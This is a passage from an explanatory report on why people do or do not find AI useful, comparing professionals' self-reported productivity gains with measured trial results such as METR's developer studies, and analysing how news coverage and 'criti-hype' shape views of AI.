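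Interviews are good for finding reasons pollsters didn't think to list and for seeing how one person's reasons fit together. For example, Claude users who valued AI's emotional support were about three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Even 80,508 interviews are much worse at showing how common a reason is. The count also depends on who classifies the answers and how. The share citing unreliability is 27% if Claude counts only answers to the question about worries, and 37% if it counts complaints about bad decisions anywhere in the conversation.

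People may not know where their opinions came from. A non-user who says chatbots are inaccurate may have seen one make a mistake, heard about a mistake from a relative, or read a headline, and may not remember which. Stated reasons therefore can't show how much of public opinion comes from the media.

### Capable but unwanted

Many people think AI works but still don't want it. In Anthropic's survey, 75% of Americans said AI was at least as good as people at research. Yet even for the tasks they rated it best at, nearly half wanted no AI involved in their own jobs. They were more willing to accept AI for tasks they thought it did well, so usefulness matters to them, but it can't be their only concern.

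Distrust of AI companies is another reason people give. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% trusted these companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 43% for independent experts. Anthropic, itself an AI company, had no obvious reason to understate that figure. People can distrust a company and still find its product useful, but distrust can also lead them to doubt the product. A Dutch office worker told Anthropic's interviewer that if AI is mostly built for advertising and spying, everything "smart" will work slightly against its owner.

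Moral objections to AI have even less to do with its usefulness. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) collected ethical reasons for not using AI from scientists who write code. Of the 74 mentions the researchers categorized, 25 concerned the environment and 24 concerned AI companies' practices, such as how they train their models. Improving the chatbots would not resolve either concern. But another 13 mentions expressed a general mistrust of AI systems, and 5 expressed a fear that bad code would spread. These are largely complaints about quality, although the researchers classified them as ethical.

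Some artists object to how AI companies obtained their training material. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) draws on interviews with queer artists in spring 2024. The study focused on refusal after most people who answered its recruitment surveys turned out to dislike generative AI. An artist who doesn't want her drawings used to train an image generator has just as much reason to object if the generator works well.

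These studies do not show how many people in the general public avoid AI on moral grounds. In Anthropic's interviews, 4% mentioned environmental harm and 4% mentioned rights over data and creative work, but people with strong objections are unlikely to have a Claude account.

Other people's disapproval also matters, at least in some jobs. Teachers interviewed for *Relief or displacement?* (2025) said students had noticed them using ChatGPT and accused them of cheating. Few of the non-users Pew surveyed said they avoided chatbots for fear of judgement, perhaps because most didn't want to use one anyway.

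### AI that nobody asked for

Some people encounter AI without choosing to. Pew found that 60% of adults read AI search summaries and 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries without using chatbots. Another 10% of adults weren't sure whether they had read a summary. People can find these summaries useful and still resent having no say in whether they get them. It's hard to say how common this objection is. In Anthropic's study, 22% of participants raised worries about autonomy, but that broad category includes AI making decisions without oversight as well as "forced AI adoption".

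The evidence is better on "AI slop", the popular term for low-quality generated content, such as the cartoon cat melodramas that fill some video feeds. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) studied how Reddit users talk about it, using 516 posts and comments from six forums that contained the phrase "AI slop" and dated from January 2023 to October 2025. Li read them, along with the images and videos they discussed, and grouped them into themes, which Banks then reviewed. A post could fall under several themes, so the theme counts add up to more than 516.

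| Theme | Posts | What people wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Distorted images (108), cruelty and other moral offences (92), stories that make no sense (63), falsehoods (39), being made by AI at all (35) |
| Platforms pushing it | 110 | Flooded feeds (43), platforms getting worse (41), no way to opt out (30), suspicious likes and views (19) |
| Resistance | 103 | Blaming those responsible (60), warning of harm to society (25), trying to avoid or block it (24) |
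| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoying it (68), missing the older internet (12) |

These numbers don't measure how many people dislike AI content. "Slop" is an insult, so the search mostly found people who were already annoyed, and some of the forums exist to collect bad examples. That makes the 68 posts from people who enjoyed AI content more surprising. Several of these people argued that what they liked was too good to be slop.

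Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe chooses the task, benefits if the answer is good and can discard it if it isn't. Slop appears in people's feeds without their asking for it, and the benefit may go to a stranger who earns money from the views. Some posters were still shown slop after clicking "not interested" hundreds of times. A bad recipe might convince someone that chatbots are no use for cooking, whereas a feed full of fake kittens is more likely to convince them that AI is making the internet worse, an opinion they could hold while using a chatbot every day.

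This may be one reason people rate AI better for themselves than for society, but Li and Banks didn't know whether the posters used AI tools, so their study can't confirm it. Better software will probably fix the distorted faces, the most common complaint, but it won't stop the feeds from filling up or satisfy the people behind those 35 posts, who objected to the content because a machine had made it.

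## What professionals say, and how it compares with measured results

Professionals who use AI in work they know well can usually tell whether its answers are right, unlike a patient asking a chatbot about a lab result. That makes their opinions worth hearing, and most of them say AI helps. But their expertise doesn't necessarily make them better judges of how much time it saves. When researchers have compared professionals' estimates of the time saved with records of their work, the estimates have sometimes been much too high and sometimes too low.

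### Scientists save hours and spend some of them checking

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group. Nearly half said they use some form of AI every day. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research.

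Seven hours is probably too high as an average for all scientists. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes it as the average among those who reported a net saving, so it leaves out anyone who broke even or lost time. If a fifth of the scientists had saved nothing, for example, the average for the whole group would be about 5.6 hours. The researchers also recruited through online panels, and Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, says these may have brought in too many frequent AI users. Google, which makes the Gemini chatbot, has an obvious interest in the result, although it also published some less flattering findings.

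Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is 1 hour 45 minutes of checking.

Faster thinking doesn't necessarily lead to faster discovery. In the survey, 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments. If a laboratory can test five hypotheses a month and AI helps its staff go from five good ideas a month to eight, the staff have become more productive at finding ideas, but the backlog grows by three each month.

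How much this matters depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it to check a prediction about it. Codreanu made a similar point to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the tasks AI may not yet be good at still limit discovery. So how many hours AI saves a scientist is a separate question from how fast her field progresses, and only the first is about personal usefulness.

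*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of its own scientific users, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Because it used message records, its findings don't depend on the scientists' memory. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more expertise.

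In the same study, Liao and colleagues report that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. This is the study's most quotable figure, but it is much weaker evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the 250 respondents were asked to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI, so their answers are forecasts about a hypothetical case.

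### Developers like the results more than the tools

Software developers also report gains. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of respondents said AI coding tools had increased their productivity slightly or significantly, and two people said the tools had reduced it. The percentages fit a small sample of about 62 people. The study also used logs of developers' typing, in which the number of characters typed grew by 587 a month among AI users and 75 among non-users. That fits the survey responses, but more typing doesn't always produce more useful software, and developers who were already taking on more work may have been quicker to adopt AI.

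*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports developers' answers to the same questions in two rounds, with 95 developers taking part in both. The developers found AI most helpful for repetitive work and for getting started, such as building a quick prototype. One said that it sometimes boosted productivity and sometimes wasted time on made-up answers and code that needed fixing. In the second round, the developers whose main worry was becoming dependent on the tools reported the largest gains. This makes sense, since people have little reason to fear depending on something that doesn't help them.

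*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that most outcomes, such as speed and the amount of work completed, tended to be positive, while developers' assessments of the AI itself were often negative. Positive results were most common in the studies that relied on perceptions, while objective measurements produced more neutral and negative results.

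Platformer reports that in a survey of almost 50,000 workers by the consultancy PwC, 92% of those who use AI daily said they were more productive than their peers. But people who get little out of AI are unlikely to use it every day, so the figure is a poor guide to what AI would do for the average worker. Platformer suspects that some, but not all, of the gain is an illusion.

### AI practitioners are more hopeful than the public

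In two surveys, the people who research and build AI were more than three times as likely as the public to view its long-term impact favourably. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports the first survey, conducted in 2025, and compares it with a 2025 report by Pew Research Center.

| | Loakman and Lin | Pew Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners or experts who are favourable | 33% | 56% |
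| Members of the public who are favourable | 10% | 17% |
| Who the practitioners are | 76 academics and industry professionals | Over 1,000 authors of AI publications |
| Who the public are | 212 volunteers | Over 5,000 members of Pew's panel |
| Where they live | Mostly Europe | United States |

Loakman and Lin's samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why both of their groups were more pessimistic than Pew's. Random samples of these sizes would have margins of error of about 11 points for the practitioners and 4 for the public, and the gaps from Pew's figures are larger than that.

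Recruitment is a more likely explanation. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site where people answer one another's questionnaires. People who volunteer for a survey about AI probably have strong feelings about it, and 83% of Loakman and Lin's public respondents called AI's current impact on society negative. Pew's randomly recruited panel is a better guide to the public than a group of volunteers, although the two researchers object that using a panel produces a substantial response bias. Pew's result also looks stable, since Pew found almost the same share in February 2026.

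Location probably matters less, because Pew's international surveys found less concern about AI in many other countries than in the United States. There is no obvious reason to expect a mostly European sample to be more pessimistic. The two studies also defined expertise differently. Pew's experts had published on AI, while Loakman and Lin let people identify themselves as practitioners and removed those who rated their own knowledge below 3 out of 5.

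Both studies find a gap in the same direction, and it has several plausible causes. Practitioners have more experience with AI at work, where most use chatbots and specialized coding models. Fewer than 30% of Loakman and Lin's public respondents use any AI at work. Practitioners also have more to gain from AI, a conflict of interest that Loakman and Lin raise when discussing copyright. In their results, 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train AI on public data without consent. People who expect AI to do good are also probably more likely to enter the field.

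However, 51% of Loakman and Lin's practitioners expected AI's long-term impact to be negative, while 33% expected it to be positive. The researchers suggest that some of the pessimists stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. Among the public, the views of people who worked in other areas of technology didn't differ significantly from those of people who didn't work in technology, so being comfortable with computers may not be enough to change someone's mind.

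### The developers who thought they were faster

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether professionals can judge their own gains. For a trial in early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial worked like this:

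1. Each developer listed real work their project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add. There were 246 tasks in all, and they took two hours on average.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.
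4. The developer did the work, usually while recording their screen, and logged the time it took, including any changes another programmer asked for afterwards.
5. At the end of the study, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

The researchers then calculated the effect of AI as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative result means AI saved time. Before starting, the developers expected −24%. Afterwards, they believed the answer had been −20%. The logged times gave +19%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes, believed they had needed about 80, and actually needed 119. Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

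The researchers adjusted the +19% estimate for task difficulty. Tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw data, but by chance they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the trial gave reasonable evidence of a slowdown but only a rough idea of its size.

The developers logged their own time, a possible weakness, but the researchers had screen recordings to compare with the logs. In their analysis of how developers spent their time, they excluded tasks where the two differed by more than 20%. Self-logging makes the result more striking, because the developers' impressions conflicted with their own records.

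The recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They also spent somewhat more time idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-serving contributors have. The fifth cause was the developers' optimism about AI. They could choose when to use it, so if they had known exactly when it would help, having access to it should hardly have slowed them down.

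The trial does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general, even in 2025. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well have sped up people working on small new projects or in code they didn't know.

### Other trials found gains

People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. In a 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, Peng and colleagues gave freelance developers a single self-contained task, writing a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster, but *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that they estimated their gain at about 35%.

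Cui and colleagues ran a much larger trial, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. As *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes, AI raised productivity by 26% on average, mostly among junior staff. Senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing, which fits METR's result better than the average does.

These trials also measured different things, as the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) points out. METR defined the tasks in advance and timed them. Other workplace studies have counted lines of code or batches of changes. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise such counts without more work getting done. For example, a developer may split one large change into three small ones, or accept longer code that does the same job.

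### Newer tools probably do save time

METR's first result no longer describes current AI coding tools. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including AI agents. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
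| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the times alone don't prove that AI helped. METR believes the results understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

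Suppose a developer has ten tasks that normally take equally long, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The trial should measure a time saving of about 25% if she submits all ten, but none if she holds back the five that AI would speed up.

One weakness of this argument is that developers held back tasks because they *expected* AI to help, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong. METR also relied on conversations with participants when it concluded that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026. Still, the times moved in the same direction, and METR (2026) says in a February progress report that recent models cause "material acceleration". It also calls this trial method unreliable, and the size of the gain remains uncertain.

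METR has since tried other methods. One of its researchers used records of coding sessions to estimate how long seven of its technical staff would have taken to do the same work without AI. METR (2026) estimates that tasks done with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, in January 2026 would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. The researcher calls this a soft upper bound because people choose which tasks to give an agent, and a task done ten times faster may not be worth ten times as much.

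METR's newest experiment avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone used AI, so the result measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the full benefit of using AI. The speedup also suggests why a trial from early 2025 is a poor guide to late 2026.

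The most ambitious attempt, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered a whole company. A small team examined internal data on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The gain also may not carry over to an ordinary office, because Anthropic builds AI and its staff have the newest models and know them well.

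### Why people misjudge their own time

People almost never do the same task both with and without AI, so they know roughly how long the work took but have to guess how long it would have taken otherwise. The developers in METR's first trial were fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long and which short. For tasks with AI, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, where 1 is the maximum. But someone who guesses 40 minutes for every one-hour task and 80 minutes for every two-hour task would score 1 while guessing a third too low every time. Being able to rank tasks by length therefore doesn't help much with estimating how much time AI adds or saves.

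The developers may also have confused effort with time. Some said that AI made the work less tiring, and ten minutes spent waiting for an answer may feel shorter than ten minutes of hard thinking. Becker and colleagues couldn't establish how much this contributed. If it did, the developers were right to feel that they had gained something, but AI had made the work easier rather than faster.

AI also changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and managers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

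METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. Say it takes her one hour instead of ten. She can truthfully report being ten times as fast, but she hasn't saved nine hours, because she would never have built the dashboard without AI. The dashboard may also not matter much to her project.

The value figures are probably too high as well. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with good experiences of AI may have been more likely to respond. METR examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected.

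### When self-reports are worth believing

People are more reliable about things they can observe directly. A scientist knows whether she uses AI every day and roughly how often she has to correct it, and she is the best judge of whether it makes her work more pleasant. Her estimate that it saves her "seven hours a week" is less reliable, because she has to imagine a week without it. The chatbot users who told Pew that chatbots help their productivity had to make the same kind of comparison.

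Survey answers can be consistent without being accurate. METR removed only 10 of its 359 original responses for contradictions and similar faults, but a person who mistakenly believes AI has doubled the value of their work will give the same answer every time. Asking what people would give up for AI provides slightly better evidence. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which roughly fits a large perceived gain. But the choice was hypothetical, and METR had only estimates of people's salaries.

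Trends can be more informative than single figures if people make the same kind of mistake each time. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. This increase fits the direction of METR's trial results. However, respondents gave both estimates in 2026, so the 2025 figure relies on memory. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would avoid this problem and test their forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

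METR also recommends asking managers and productivity researchers how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become, because they may give less biased answers than the people doing the work. Managers see what a team produces over several months, including work that nobody needed. But managers who chose and paid for the tools have their own reasons to believe the tools work.

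## How news coverage presents AI's usefulness

Few people read trials of AI's effect on productivity. They often hear about other people's results with AI through the news, sometimes before anyone outside the company that developed the product has tested it. Researchers study this coverage through content analysis, in which people or language models sort a collection of articles by tone, subject and sources. This method measures what news outlets publish, but researchers need experiments to find out whether readers believe it.

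### From a launch to a headline

A company that launches an AI product chooses the task for the demonstration, so the audience sees the product succeed but doesn't learn how often it fails. Executives' forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody can yet test what a model will do in two years. Reporters have a good reason to quote executives, who have seen unreleased products. But executives also have to attract customers and investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

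Carma, a media-monitoring company, analysed 12,000 articles that 500 outlets worldwide published in 2025. Chief executives were the most visible group of commentators and the most consistently positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI received about a third of the coverage of AI leaders and Elon Musk another 27%.

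The label "AI" may change which sources reporters use. *AI hype in journalism*, an editorial introducing a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, notes that reporters used to rely on government officials and administrators for stories about automation, but turned to technology executives once the stories were about "AI". News organisations can also gain from the label. Associated Press staff rebranded existing automation projects as AI, which helped them win funding and status.

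Headlines can also exaggerate. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* criticizes headlines such as "AI will replace creative talent", which overstates the dangers, and "AI will diagnose diseases", which overstates the benefits. Both use "will" for something that is only possible.

Headlines can omit qualifications that the article includes. A mild example comes from coverage of OpenAI's 2026 study of scientists, in which nearly all the survey's respondents forecast that AI would speed up a hypothetical discovery. The news site EconoTimes ran the headline "OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery". The headline is accurate, but only the article explains that the question was hypothetical. The decimal point also makes the guesses of 244 people look like a precise measurement. Someone who reads only the headline could easily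 conclude that scientists had observed AI speeding up discovery.

Commentators can also exaggerate AI's usefulness. *Against credulous AI hype* criticizes podcast host Rob Wiblin's response to Anthropic's 2026 announcement of its Mythos model. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, and called this a good proxy for how much more useful its previous model had become. Revenue is some evidence of usefulness, since customers rarely keep paying for a tool that doesn't work. But it also grows when more customers sign up, so it can more than triple without the product becoming any more useful to each customer.

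### Before ChatGPT, companies supplied much of the story

The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) summarizes a study of eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem at hand.

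J. Scott Brennen, who led the study, noted that news organisations had been cutting specialist science and technology reporting. A general reporter probably relies more on a company to explain what its product does. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen describes similar findings from Canada, where outlets treated AI more as business news than as science. He also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and focused on the economy.

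The clearest evidence on whom reporters quote about AI comes from the United States. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Three trained graduate students recorded whether each article emphasized benefits or drawbacks and whether it quoted anyone with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers who were developing it.

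| Whom the reporter quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody invested in the product | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The choice of source probably explains only part of this difference. A reporter covering a launch usually calls the company, while one covering a wrongful arrest calls the defence lawyer, so the event influences both the sources and the tone. Reporters can also be critical without quoting a critic. Among articles with only invested sources, 38% in *The New York Times* emphasized costs, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

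The three newspapers published fairly little hype. Most articles made no grand promises. Those that did appear usually took up a sentence or two and came from people invested in the product. Vicsek and colleagues found more statements about AI falling short of earlier expectations than about it changing the world. More than half the articles mentioned technical limitations. *The Wall Street Journal* was the most positive, but it was no more prone to hype than the others and published several articles criticizing hype.

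Forecasts were the most optimistic part of the coverage. About 41% of the articles compared AI's present with its future, and the vast majority of those expected improvement. Articles that quoted only people with a stake in AI were almost four times as likely to describe a brighter future as articles that quoted no such people. This is a reason to be careful with executives' predictions, but the date of the study matters too, because anyone who predicted in early 2022 that AI would soon improve enormously turned out to be right.

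### What changed after ChatGPT

The number of articles about AI rose sharply in 2023, and reporters paid more attention to its risks. In the year before ChatGPT, only 5 of the 208 articles mentioned fears of massive job losses. By 2024, such fears were common in American coverage, along with concerns about disinformation, biased algorithms, environmental harm and threats to human existence, according to the thesis *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Framing Generative AI* that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy.

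News coverage of AI can pay more attention to risk and still be more positive than negative overall. Vicsek and colleagues, reviewing other research, report that some studies found more emphasis on risks after ChatGPT's release, while one found that positive coverage still dominated. In Carma's analysis of global coverage in 2025, 57% was positive. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classed 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative.

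About three quarters of those headlines were therefore neutral, but a neutral headline such as "OpenAI releases new model" can still give a company useful publicity. Studies of headlines and studies of whole articles measure different things, so the difference between 57% positive and 18.3% does not show that the press changed.

Coverage of AI in health became more positive over time. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,773 news articles, research press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024. Those that mentioned risks mostly warned about inaccurate information, and rarely explained that a chatbot generates new text rather than looking up an existing answer. Readers need that explanation to understand why a chatbot can give confident medical advice that has no source. News articles and press releases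 were more likely to mention risks than TikTok videos and Reddit posts.

### Why North American AI news is gloomier

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared English-language news from four regions, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They chose 12 news organisations:

- **North America:** *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Canada's *Globe and Mail*.
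- **China:** *South China Morning Post* and *China Daily*.
- **India:** *The Times of India*, *Hindustan Times* and *The Hindu*.
- **The Middle East:** *The National*, *Gulf News* and *Al Jazeera English*.

A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles, but many mentioned AI only in passing or were about Air India. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o list three central topics for each article and kept the 8,924 that had AI as a central topic. They also kept 4,000 of the rejected articles, 1,000 chosen at random from each region, to check whether a region's news was gloomy in general. This brought the full set to 12,924 articles.

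GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each rated the tone of every article, stated the lesson a reader might take from it (its "moral"), and reduced that lesson to a few keywords. Words such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability" counted as caution, while "progress", "efficiency" and "growth" counted as innovation. People checked the keywords for 100 of the articles and found at least 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's moderately relevant or better. However, the two models' lists of the most common keywords overlapped only modestly.

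Articles about AI were negative more often in North America than in other regions, but in every region they were negative less often than the comparison articles on other subjects. In North America, 33.1% of AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of the comparison articles. In the other regions, the shares were 12.8% to 14.7% for AI articles and 14.9% to 24.5% for the comparison articles.

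North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson. When the researchers adjusted for tone, in effect comparing articles with a similar tone, the gap fell to 5.0 points. About two thirds of the gap was therefore associated with the generally more negative tone of North American articles. After the adjustment, North American articles were still more likely to carry a cautionary lesson than those from China and India, but they no longer differed clearly from those from the Middle East.

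Adjusting for tone can remove some of the worry the researchers wanted to measure, since an article may be negative because the reporter is worried about AI. The comparison articles are therefore better evidence that North American news is negative in general, but they aren't a random sample of the news, because all of them contain the search terms. The tone question printed in the paper also asks how a story represents AI. If the models answered that question about articles on other subjects, their ratings of those articles may not mean much.

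The regional difference may also reflect conditions in the other regions as much as in North America. *China Daily*, for example, is state-run, and its editors have little freedom to contradict a government that promotes AI. The study ends before autumn 2024, so it can't show how newspapers have covered the much more capable systems released since.

### Does the press sell AI or scare people off it?

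People in the technology industry often complain that reporters are obsessed with killer robots, while many media researchers criticize reporters for repeating the industry's claims. Nielsen mostly agrees with the researchers, though much of his evidence predates ChatGPT.

The industry's influence is easiest to see in business news. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, read 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. They classed 47% as positive, 32% as neutral and 21% as negative, based on the headline and subheading. The most common subject, in a third of the articles, was companies' strategy and positioning. Trade publications were more positive than national news media, which published more about employees and regulation.

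Companies that don't use AI received little coverage, and it was often negative. Yet only 42% of Danish companies used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat. Editors understandably favor companies that start using AI, because those companies have done something new. But a manager who relied on these articles could easily overestimate how many competitors use AI, and would learn little about why others had decided against it.

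The best evidence for the complaint that coverage is too negative is Piper and Pearman's finding that a third of North American AI articles were negative, more than twice the share elsewhere. Negative stories were most common in politics, entertainment and law, while healthcare and finance got more positive coverage. Journalists also have a commercial reason to frighten people. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Ryan Heath, formerly of Axios, says he isn't surprised that negative scenarios get more clicks.

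The North American comparison articles were even more negative than those about AI, so this evidence doesn't support the charge that the press singles AI out for criticism. The complaint that the press promotes AI has better support, at least for business news, although the American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied did little to promote it. A reader's impression depends heavily on the outlet and the subject. In the year before ChatGPT's release, 58% of AI articles in *The Wall Street Journal* emphasized benefits, while half of those in *The Washington Post* emphasized costs.

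American outlets also differ in which dangers they emphasize. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to identify risks in online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Left-leaning US outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks, while right-leaning ones wrote most about misuse of AI by criminals and others. The study included only articles without a paywall or sign-up page, so its sample may reflect what people read for free better than studies of subscription newspapers do.

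Tone alone can't settle either complaint, because it doesn't measure accuracy. A glowing report about AI's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis would count as positive and be entirely correct. But a reporter who interviewed the developers in METR's first trial would have heard that AI saved them time, when their logged times showed that it had slowed them down. An article based on those interviews would have been wrong without quoting anyone from an AI company. To find out how much of the coverage is hype, researchers would have to compare each claim with the evidence available when it was published, which is much slower than rating headlines.

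In an earlier project by the same Danish institute, several companies asked for more practical reporting on how businesses use AI, instead of articles that call it a threat or a revolution. Vestergaard and colleagues also recommend that reporters investigate whether AI delivers what companies promise. For example, if a company announced that AI would save its staff a day a week, a reporter could return six months later and ask the staff whether it had.

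### How a frightening story can advertise a product

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, argued in 2021 that critics often exaggerate the technology they attack. He calls this "criti-hype", and *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". A critic who wants to show that a product is dangerous has a reason to accept its maker's claims about its power, since a product that barely works sounds less threatening.

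*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the argument to software that supposedly recognizes emotions. US Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. That would require software that can read emotions, which its makers claim it can do and the paper disputes. An employer considering it for job interviews might take the senator's warning as confirmation that it works. The warning also draws attention away from a more likely harm, that an applicant loses the job because the software misjudged them.

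Warnings about AI's power can suit AI companies for the same reason. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, an introduction to a podcast interview with Vinsel, calls claims that technology could ruin us "what people tell you when they're selling something". Some critics with nothing to sell use similar language. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes a *New York Times* opinion piece in which Tristan Harris, Yuval Noah Harari and Aza Raskin wrote of AI's "godlike powers". Vinsel dismissed Harris and Harari as writing without evidence. A reader persuaded by such an article might want to avoid AI but still believe it can do almost anything.

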